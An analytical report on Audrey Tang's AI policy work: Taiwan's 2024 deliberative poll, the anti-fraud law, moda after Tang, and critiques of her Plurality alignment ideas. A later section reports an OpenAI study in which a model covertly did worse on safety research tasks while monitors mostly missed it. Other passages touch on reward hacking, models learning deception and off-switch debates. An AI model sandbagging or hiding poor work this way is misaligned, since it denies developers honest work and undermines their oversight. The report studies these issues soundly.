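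The participants were unusually well educated. About 88% had a college degree or more, including 34.7% with a graduate degree. The organisers wanted about 54% of the sample to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with a national survey of employees, but 92.7% did. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, which does not correct for education. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. The poll therefore shows what educated internet users in Taiwan thought after discussing the issue. It is weaker evidence of what people who rarely use computers think, though they may be especially vulnerable to online deception.

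The ministry gives two totals for participants, 447 and 436. According to Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, 447 people attended, and 436 of them stayed throughout and completed both surveys. The ministry's gender figures, 233 men and 213 women, add up to 446, which matches neither total. The 233 is probably a misprint for 223, which would bring the sum to 436.

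A more serious weakness is that neither the ministry nor Liu mentions a control group, meaning similar people who answer both surveys without taking part. Outside events are unlikely to have caused a 27-point fall on one question, so the poll is still good evidence that something in the process changed people's minds about algorithms. The changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, because participants were rating moda at an event it had commissioned, and some may have rated it higher out of politeness.

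### The companies and the AI Evaluation Center

On 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after the poll, Tang took the results to representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. She presented three expectations that had won overwhelming support: chatbots should identify themselves as AI and cite their sources, platforms should suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and AI tools should add watermarks or other signs of origin to their output. She did not mention the drop in support for publishing algorithms.

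The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Google said that YouTube had begun in March to make creators disclose realistic AI-generated videos, with penalties to follow. OpenAI was adding information about its images' origin to the files, but its representative, Teddy Lee, acknowledged that anyone could remove it by taking a screenshot. Meta's Max Chen objected that AI-generated content is not necessarily harmful, and said that Meta judges harmful posts by the same rules however people make them. The companies had to answer in public, and Tang published the transcript, but the meeting produced little evidence that the poll had changed their plans.

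Tang also wanted the companies to let the AI Evaluation Center test their models. moda had opened the centre with the Industrial Technology Research Institute in December 2023, and it was starting with language models. One of its tests checked whether a model used Taiwanese vocabulary, for example by translating "potato" with the word common in Taiwan rather than mainland China. Tang wanted the centre to have access shortly before each release so that it could warn a company if a new version was worse.

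Google preferred to provide documents on its models' uses and risks, because submitting a model might conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets. Tang explained that the centre only needed to send questions to the model and read its answers, and Google's representative promised to consult her colleagues. Microsoft declined to comment because it licensed its models from OpenAI. Lee thought OpenAI could offer something like its existing access programme for researchers, but he had to ask the team that ran it. Chen said anyone could already test Meta's open models, and offered to show the centre's standards to Meta's product teams.

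Tang counted the last two answers as "essentially two commitments". The Ministry of Digital Affairs then announced that all the companies were positive about testing and that Meta and OpenAI had indicated "preliminary agreement". This overstated the two answers, which were an offer to ask a team and an offer to pass on some standards.

The centre was still operating on 1 May 2026, when it published results for open-source models on three measures: Taiwanese values, and the Chinese and social studies papers of the college entrance exam. A domestic company, APMIC, became the first to agree to publication, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a meeting of department heads. These tests are useful for checking whether a model understands Taiwan, but they don't measure how well it resists spreading falsehoods, which is closer to what 87.9% of the participants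 had asked for. As Tang had told the companies, the centre also doesn't need permission to test open models, so these results give little indication of whether her request for early access succeeded.

### The anti-fraud law

Tang later said that the assembly led to Taiwan's 2024 anti-fraud law and that scam advertisements had disappeared by 2025. The ministry's documents support more modest versions of both claims.

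At the April meeting, Tang already referred to an "upcoming" anti-fraud act that would include some of the measures under discussion. That same week, moda became the authority responsible for large online advertising platforms. In its report on the poll, the ministry writes that the public's opinions "correspond to" a draft the Cabinet had recently proposed. The draft prohibited fraudulent content in online advertisements and required advertisers to disclose any deepfake or AI-generated image of a person.

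The second of these rules matches the views of participants, 89.7% of whom supported labels on AI-generated content. But none of the 17 proposals mentioned fraud or advertising, and the ministry had been scanning online advertisements for likely scams since December 2023, three months before the assembly. The poll probably helped to justify a policy the government was already working on.

The figures on scam advertisements also come from moda, which counted high-risk cases in its own scans:

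| Type of advertisement | Highest week of 2024 | Weekly average, January 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment offers | 77,484 | about 5,282 | 93% |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | about 902 | 98% |

Scam advertisements had therefore become much rarer, though the scans were still finding thousands a week. Comparing the worst week of one year with the average week of a later month makes the fall look larger than comparing two averages would. The scans also count only what the ministry's software recognises, so they would miss advertisements by scammers who had learned to avoid it.

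Even if the whole fall is real, it is hard to know how much of it the law caused. The government also introduced identity checks on platforms and a public website for reporting scams. The assembly's clearest contribution, the demand for labels, is probably not the main cause, because a criminal willing to impersonate a celebrity has little reason to label the advertisement honestly.

### The ministry after Tang

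After Tang left in May 2024, the next minister, Yennun Huang, organised the ministry's work around what he called three arrows: fighting fraud, strengthening digital resilience and developing the digital economy. Lin Yi-jing, one of Huang's deputies, had succeeded him by December 2025.

Two departments kept their names from Tang's time for several months under Huang. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第5次主管會議紀錄* (2024), minutes from 15 October 2024, still lists the heads of Democracy Network and Plural Innovation. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第8次主管會議紀錄* (2025), minutes from 22 January 2025, lists the same two people as heads of Digital International and Data Innovation. The ministry therefore changed the names between those dates, but neither set of minutes gives a reason.

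The departments kept some of their earlier work. Digital International develops a digital wallet that lets people prove facts about themselves, such as being a student, continuing Tang's interest in identity without a central issuer. Data Innovation manages open government data and the domestic Presidential Hackathon. Tang had wanted the Democracy Network department to build ties with journalists and campaigners under authoritarian governments. The department's new name does not suggest this aim, and the aim is missing from its entries in the ministry's 2026 plan, *數位發展部 115 年度施政計畫*.

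Huang's ministry presented the new priorities as a response to the public. In a December 2024 report to the legislature's Transportation Committee, moda wrote that people's expectations of it had become more pressing and that it had thoroughly reviewed its priorities to meet them. At a press briefing, the head of its digital government department defended the ministry differently, explaining that his staff rarely serve the public directly but help other ministries with shared systems, such as secure data transfer. Moda officials at the briefing also discussed the damage that budget cuts could do. Both statements suggest that the ministry felt pressure to show practical results, and fewer scam advertisements and more reliable networks are much easier to show than better deliberation.

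The ministry also returned to more conventional consultation on AI policy. In April 2025 it was leading work on a draft AI Basic Act, and Huang told staff to seek agreement through continuing dialogue with representatives of industry, government, universities and research institutes, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第11次主管會議紀錄* (2025). The ministry had also set up an advisory council on the digital economy, with members from the same groups. People from these groups know the subject well but have more at stake in the rules than most people, so a random sample of the public is a useful check on their advice.

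The legislature passed the act on 23 December 2025 and gave the lead role to the National Science and Technology Council. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had to write a framework for classifying AI risks, which other ministries would use to make rules for their own fields. The ministry's *第19次主管會議紀錄* (2025) describes the framework's four parts: understanding the basics, and identifying, assessing and responding to risks. The ministry had expected to finish by March 2026, but in late May the framework was still awaiting Cabinet approval. Lin asked staff to follow public opinion and communicate fully with "stakeholders".

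The March 2024 poll would have been a good model for a public deliberation on this framework. People could have discussed which uses of AI are too risky to allow, since that question involves values as well as technical knowledge. Tang had told the companies that she aimed to hold assemblies at least twice a year, and the ministry had promised more in its report on the poll. The 2026 plan doesn't include any. Under civic technology, it has one line on encouraging citizens to help solve public problems, and the ministry's main project in that area in 2026 invited people to build digital tools for disaster response.

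## What does Plurality say about AI alignment, and does the argument hold?

Tang sees AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions, as partly a problem of democracy. Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, gives three premises:

1. What counts as aligned depends on the society where people use the system. A model that puts free expression first is also more useful to scammers, and societies will differ on how to settle that conflict.
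2. A few people at a few companies now make these choices. They pick the training data and objectives, publish broad principles such as "be helpful", and decide in private how to apply them.
3. Social media companies governed posts in the same centralised way and failed, because no small team can write rules that suit every culture. Tang's example is Facebook, which did not stop the Myanmar military's disinformation against the Rohingya.

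Tang concludes that the people AI affects need continuing power to correct it. She cites moda's 2024 deliberative poll as proof that this works, but the ministry's own records support only a weaker claim.

Context matters for many choices, such as how a model discusses religion, but much less for whether a model may deceive its developers or help someone make a biological weapon. The comparison with social media is also weaker than it looks. Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and it might have done much better by hiring more, without giving up any control.

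In late 2025, Tang gave a similar example to Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, a podcast about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. She described an AI system that wrongly diagnosed malnutrition because its makers had little data on the local culture (Shapira and Tang). Better data might fix a factual mistake like this. Her argument is strongest where everyone knows the facts and still disagrees, since a company then has no better claim to decide than anyone else.

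### What Tang proposes

Tang wants AI companies to publish specifications of how their models should behave, with a public history of changes. A model would cite the clause behind each answer, so outsiders could check whether it follows the specification. This would make broken promises easier to spot, but a model can produce a plausible citation for an answer it reached in some other way.

Tang wants governments to make data portable, so that people can leave a harmful service without losing their contacts and history. Her model is Utah's Digital Choice Act, which requires this of social networks from July 2026, and she would extend the idea to AI services. In 2025 she also favoured subscriptions, which she thought would free companies from chasing advertising money. By July 2026 she was more suspicious of them. Tang (2026) told a workshop in Tokyo that an AI company that depends on subscriptions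 has an incentive to flatter and trap its customers. That is a problem for the market part of her plan, because the right to leave does little to help people who enjoy the flattery.

Her last proposal is for small assistants that communities adapt to their own language and customs. An early example is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI and ROOST, a group that makes online safety tools and counts Tang as a board member. A community writes its rules in plain language, and the model applies them on the community's own computers. This is a useful moderation tool, but it doesn't change the large commercial models.

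### The 6-Pack of Care

Tang and Caroline Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, introduced a more detailed framework called the 6-Pack of Care on an Oxford podcast, after listeners said they liked Plurality but wanted something they could act on (Green and Tang, 2025). The framework draws on care ethics, a branch of philosophy that starts from relationships between people who depend on each other, whereas other theories start from general rules or the best total outcome. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang argues that rules and outcomes are hard to police when an AI system acts thousands of times faster than the people overseeing it.

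The framework's website illustrates the first practice, attentiveness, with a city that sets up a chatbot to help flood victims apply for emergency cash. People describe their needs in their own languages. The team keeps disagreements visible, and each person can see how the city used her words and correct any misreading. Responsibility means committing in advance to how this input will be used. Competence means delivering help safely, with trial runs, limited permissions and a record of each decision. Responsiveness means that people can appeal and the community defines what counts as harm and repair.

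These four practices come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who later added a fifth, "caring with". Tang and Green call it solidarity, and apply it to shared standards that make cooperation the easiest choice for people and AI systems. The sixth practice, symbiosis, is their own. Each AI would serve one place or group, as a *kami*, a local spirit in Japanese Shinto, looks after one river without wanting to run the forest. Designers would cap its resources, give it an expiry date, and require a new democratic decision before anyone widened its task.

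Most of this is good advice for any public service, whether or not it uses AI. Symbiosis is the part most relevant to dangerous AI, but it is also the least developed. It depends on a very capable system respecting its limits, and Tang and Green do not explain how to train one that does.

Tang has described the framework's relationship to existing alignment work in different ways. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI* presents it as an addition to that work. In Tokyo she was much harsher, pointing out that "evals", the tests developers use on their models, is "slave" spelled backwards. She argued that training for high scores teaches a model to cheat, and that models will learn to deceive if they read about companies deactivating misbehaving predecessors. The first claim is well founded, but without tests, developers would know even less about what their models do.

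### Reverse alignment

Weyl, Evans and White (2026) extend the argument from AI systems to institutions. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system can do serious harm in a society that is not ready for it. Automation may outpace retraining, AI may produce more than people can check, and governments may gain surveillance powers without stronger rights of appeal. Weyl and his co-authors use the term "reverse alignment" for redesigning institutions, norms and skills to prevent such harm.

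Tang did not sign the essay, but she runs a project with the same name alongside Tenzin Yangtso, another contributor to *Plurality*. In a public conversation, they suggest sorting harms by whether people can undo them. Developers would test for irreversible harms, such as biological weapons, before releasing a model. Users would discover many of the reversible harms after release, and the developer would have to record each repair, show how complaints changed the model's written rules, and prove that it trained the next version on them.

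Tang gives the example of an update that stops a model from encouraging delusions in some users but also removes the empathy that others valued. She compares the right to appeal and the right to leave with a pedestrian's right of way, which stays useful however fast cars become. She also recalls an idea from moda that one supplier could not provide two adjacent layers of a system it procured. Each supplier would then keep good records, at least so that it could show when the other was at fault.

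Companies could adopt many of these practical ideas now. In *Reverse Alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader finds Weyl's argument plausible but partly familiar. That seems fair, since people have long known that new technologies need new institutions, and it is harder to decide which ones to build first.

### Community Notes as a training signal

The mechanism Tang relies on most is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The basic version of its published method predicts each rating as a sum:

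predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A generous rater has a high rater term. The product of the rater's and note's viewpoints is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the appeal that remains after accounting for viewpoint. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, without data on who is on the left or right. It penalises large note terms more than large viewpoints, so it credits a note with broad appeal only when viewpoint cannot explain the ratings.

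Suppose the general mean is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. A partisan note has a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so its predicted rating is 1 from one side and 0 from the other. A neutral note has a note term of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0, so its predicted rating is 0.75 from every rater. If 90 of 100 raters share the partisan note's viewpoint, its average is 0.9, higher than the neutral note's. But X shows only the neutral note, because it requires a note term of about 0.4.

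The same calculation could help train a language model. Developers usually reward answers that people prefer on average. In Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, they would instead train a second program to predict an answer's note term. The language model would write many answers, the second program would score them, and training would make high-scoring answers more likely.

Li, De and colleagues proposed this in 2025 for AI systems that write Community Notes, with people still deciding which notes to show. De and other researchers had tested a simpler version in *Supernotes* (2024). A language model combined existing notes into many new candidates, and a program trained on past ratings chose the one most likely to appeal to people with different viewpoints. Participants compared the chosen notes with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the AI-written note 75.2%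 of the time.

This is good evidence that software can predict broad appeal. But the researchers used the prediction to choose among finished notes, not to train the language model. A model trained to raise any score may do so in ways nobody wanted, such as flattering both sides at once. Tang accepts the general point, and told Shapira that a measure stops being a good one when a system optimises for it alone.

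Tang also says that X will train its language model, Grok, on Community Notes and then use it to rank the main feed. This would be a much larger test, but the evidence for the plan is her own account, and she is helping with the work. Community Notes has limited reach. Weyl and colleagues write that notes roughly halve the resharing of the posts they appear on, but *Supernotes* reports that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which one is proposed.

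### Experiments with public input

Anthropic and CIP, the organisation behind the Alignment Assemblies, had already tried training a model on the public's principles in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 American adults used Polis to propose and vote on principles, writing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers made a constitution from the statements that had wide support across opinion groups. It overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

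They then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, so public input did not make the model less capable, which was a reasonable worry at the time. People found the two models similarly helpful and harmless, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. But the participants took part once and had no say over later models, so they lacked the continuing power that Tang wants.

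Newer research examines whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Each person joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent that had interviewed her to argue for her, and gave her views to a single AI that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

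The researchers emphasise that agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ten-point scale they recovered just over half. Nobody in the study talked to another human, so the study cannot show whether agents could replace a citizens' assembly.

In another 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, agents got more of what their person wanted when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain extra influence, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

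### Whose values, and whether the model follows them

A reader of *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* commented that it supplements AI safety work without solving the core problem of aligning AIs. Tang replied that there are two problems. Vertical alignment makes one system loyal to the people it serves, while horizontal alignment keeps many loyal systems from driving their users into conflict. Her framework addresses the horizontal problem. The distinction is a good one, but it means her framework depends on somebody else solving the vertical problem.

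OpenAI reported a current example in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks.

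A citizens' assembly could usefully debate when a model should refuse such work. It could also adopt a rule that models must say when they are holding back, which few people would oppose. But OpenAI already wanted its model to be honest, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Writing the rule more democratically would not have made the model follow it.

Tang would limit what a system can do, so that less depends on its motives. That is a sensible precaution for a chatbot that handles flood claims, but it works less well for an AI that does research, because developers deliberately give it wide powers. Communities could also catch some failures by testing models themselves, as they do on Weval, a site where people record how models treat them. But they would struggle to detect poor work that a model hides from its own developer.

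### Bland agreement and correct minorities

Polis's bias towards inoffensive statements matters more when the results have to guide a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights, and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the opinion groups disagreed about them. A model still has to do something when the two conflict, so the developer ends up deciding a question on which the public did not agree.

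Anthis and colleagues met a similar problem when they simulated 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another. This is a good remedy that organisers of public consultations could easily copy. Tang agrees that common ground is only a beginning. She says it took three years to turn the points of agreement from Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber into working institutions.

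A minority may also be right when the majority is wrong. Tang answers that bridging helps small, coherent groups, because they are harder to win over and add more information. This is true of Polis when it identifies the minority as a group, but less so of the basic Community Notes formula, which represents each rater's viewpoint with a single number. That number captures the main division among raters, so a group that differs from others over language or disability may have little effect on it.

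Even in Polis, a small group mainly gains the power to block. If only its members recognise a danger, their warning will score badly because everyone else rejects it. The appeals and repairs in reverse alignment would protect such a group better, since one person can report a harm without first persuading her opponents.

### The race between developers

The objection that troubles AI safety researchers most is that local, limited AI will be outcompeted by systems without limits. In a conversation co-edited with Tang, plex, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, argues that a company earns more as it gives its AI more freedom, and that systems that spend resources on looking after people fall behind those that don't. Millions of people can each hand over a little more judgement to AI for convenience, without any single decision looking reckless.

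Tang accepts much of this. She agrees that a system that maximises one goal beats a more modest one by default, and that a community that looks after its people can lose to an aggressor it cannot punish. She hopes to make defence easier than attack, and then to have the larger players enforce limits on everyone else. She cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a precedent. She says that governments set a deadline before the alternatives were commercially ready, which forced companies to develop them.

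plex replies that giving up those chemicals cost companies little, and that nobody has held back a technology of AI's economic and strategic importance. It is also cheaper to hide an unrestricted system than to detect one. plex has the better of this exchange. The Montreal Protocol worked because governments could agree on which chemicals to ban and companies could replace them with products that did the same job, whereas a limited AI does less than an unlimited one almost by definition. The treaty was also a set of common rules that governments negotiated with each other, and local communities would need something similar to protect their own arrangements.

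### Catastrophic risk and slowing down

Tang takes the danger seriously. She signed the 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in the debate with Shapira she accepted that AI could improve itself very quickly. But when Shapira asked for the probability of catastrophe, she answered "Not a Number" and gave a range of 0% to 100%. She described risk as capability divided by visibility, and said that nobody can see inside current models well enough to calculate it. She did, however, put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%.

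Shapira answered that a range of 10% to 90% is wide but still informative, and that a 30% risk would clearly justify building an off switch. This is the more useful way to think about policy, since governments must decide how much to spend on precautions even without a precise number. Tang's own formula also implies that the risk grows as visibility falls.

She compared preparing an off switch for AI to preparing one for refrigeration before scientists understood the damage to the ozone layer. She called it a defensible policy but not a probable one. She would first improve measurement and develop models that people can inspect, and she argued that older designs, such as recurrent neural networks, were easier to understand. This last claim is doubtful, because a recurrent network's memory is also a list of numbers without labels. She conceded that if better designs exist and humanity still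 refuses to adopt them, "we're certainly doomed".

Shapira's main objection was that the work might take too long. He cited forecasts of very capable AI by about 2032 and noted how little the United States had improved its pandemic preparations in the five years after COVID-19 arrived. Tang answered that Taiwan began preparing for the next epidemic as soon as SARS ended, without waiting to learn when it would come. Tang's answer is a good reason to start now, but it does not show that the work will be finished in time.

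In her later statements, Tang is more open to slowing some development. In Tokyo she welcomed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for the American government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. She interpreted it as a call to stop treating AI as a slave, but the sentence she quoted offers little support for that reading. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, told the Japanese broadcaster that "AI" is as broad a term as "means of transport", which covers both bicycles and rockets. She would speed up safe uses such as translation and move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands.

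She added that irreversible harm is serious enough even if it doesn't cause extinction. For example, if an AI destroyed the online tools that countries use to work together, the next pandemic could be far worse. She was fairly relaxed about OpenAI using a large model to train a smaller one, but said people really worry about a model training a more powerful successor.

Moving computing power away from poorly understood systems would slow the most advanced development, though Tang prefers to call it a change of direction. It would also need an authority that could identify those systems and stop companies from training them. Community assistants and portable data would not provide that authority, so on this point her position is closer to her critics' than the title of her 2025 essay suggests.
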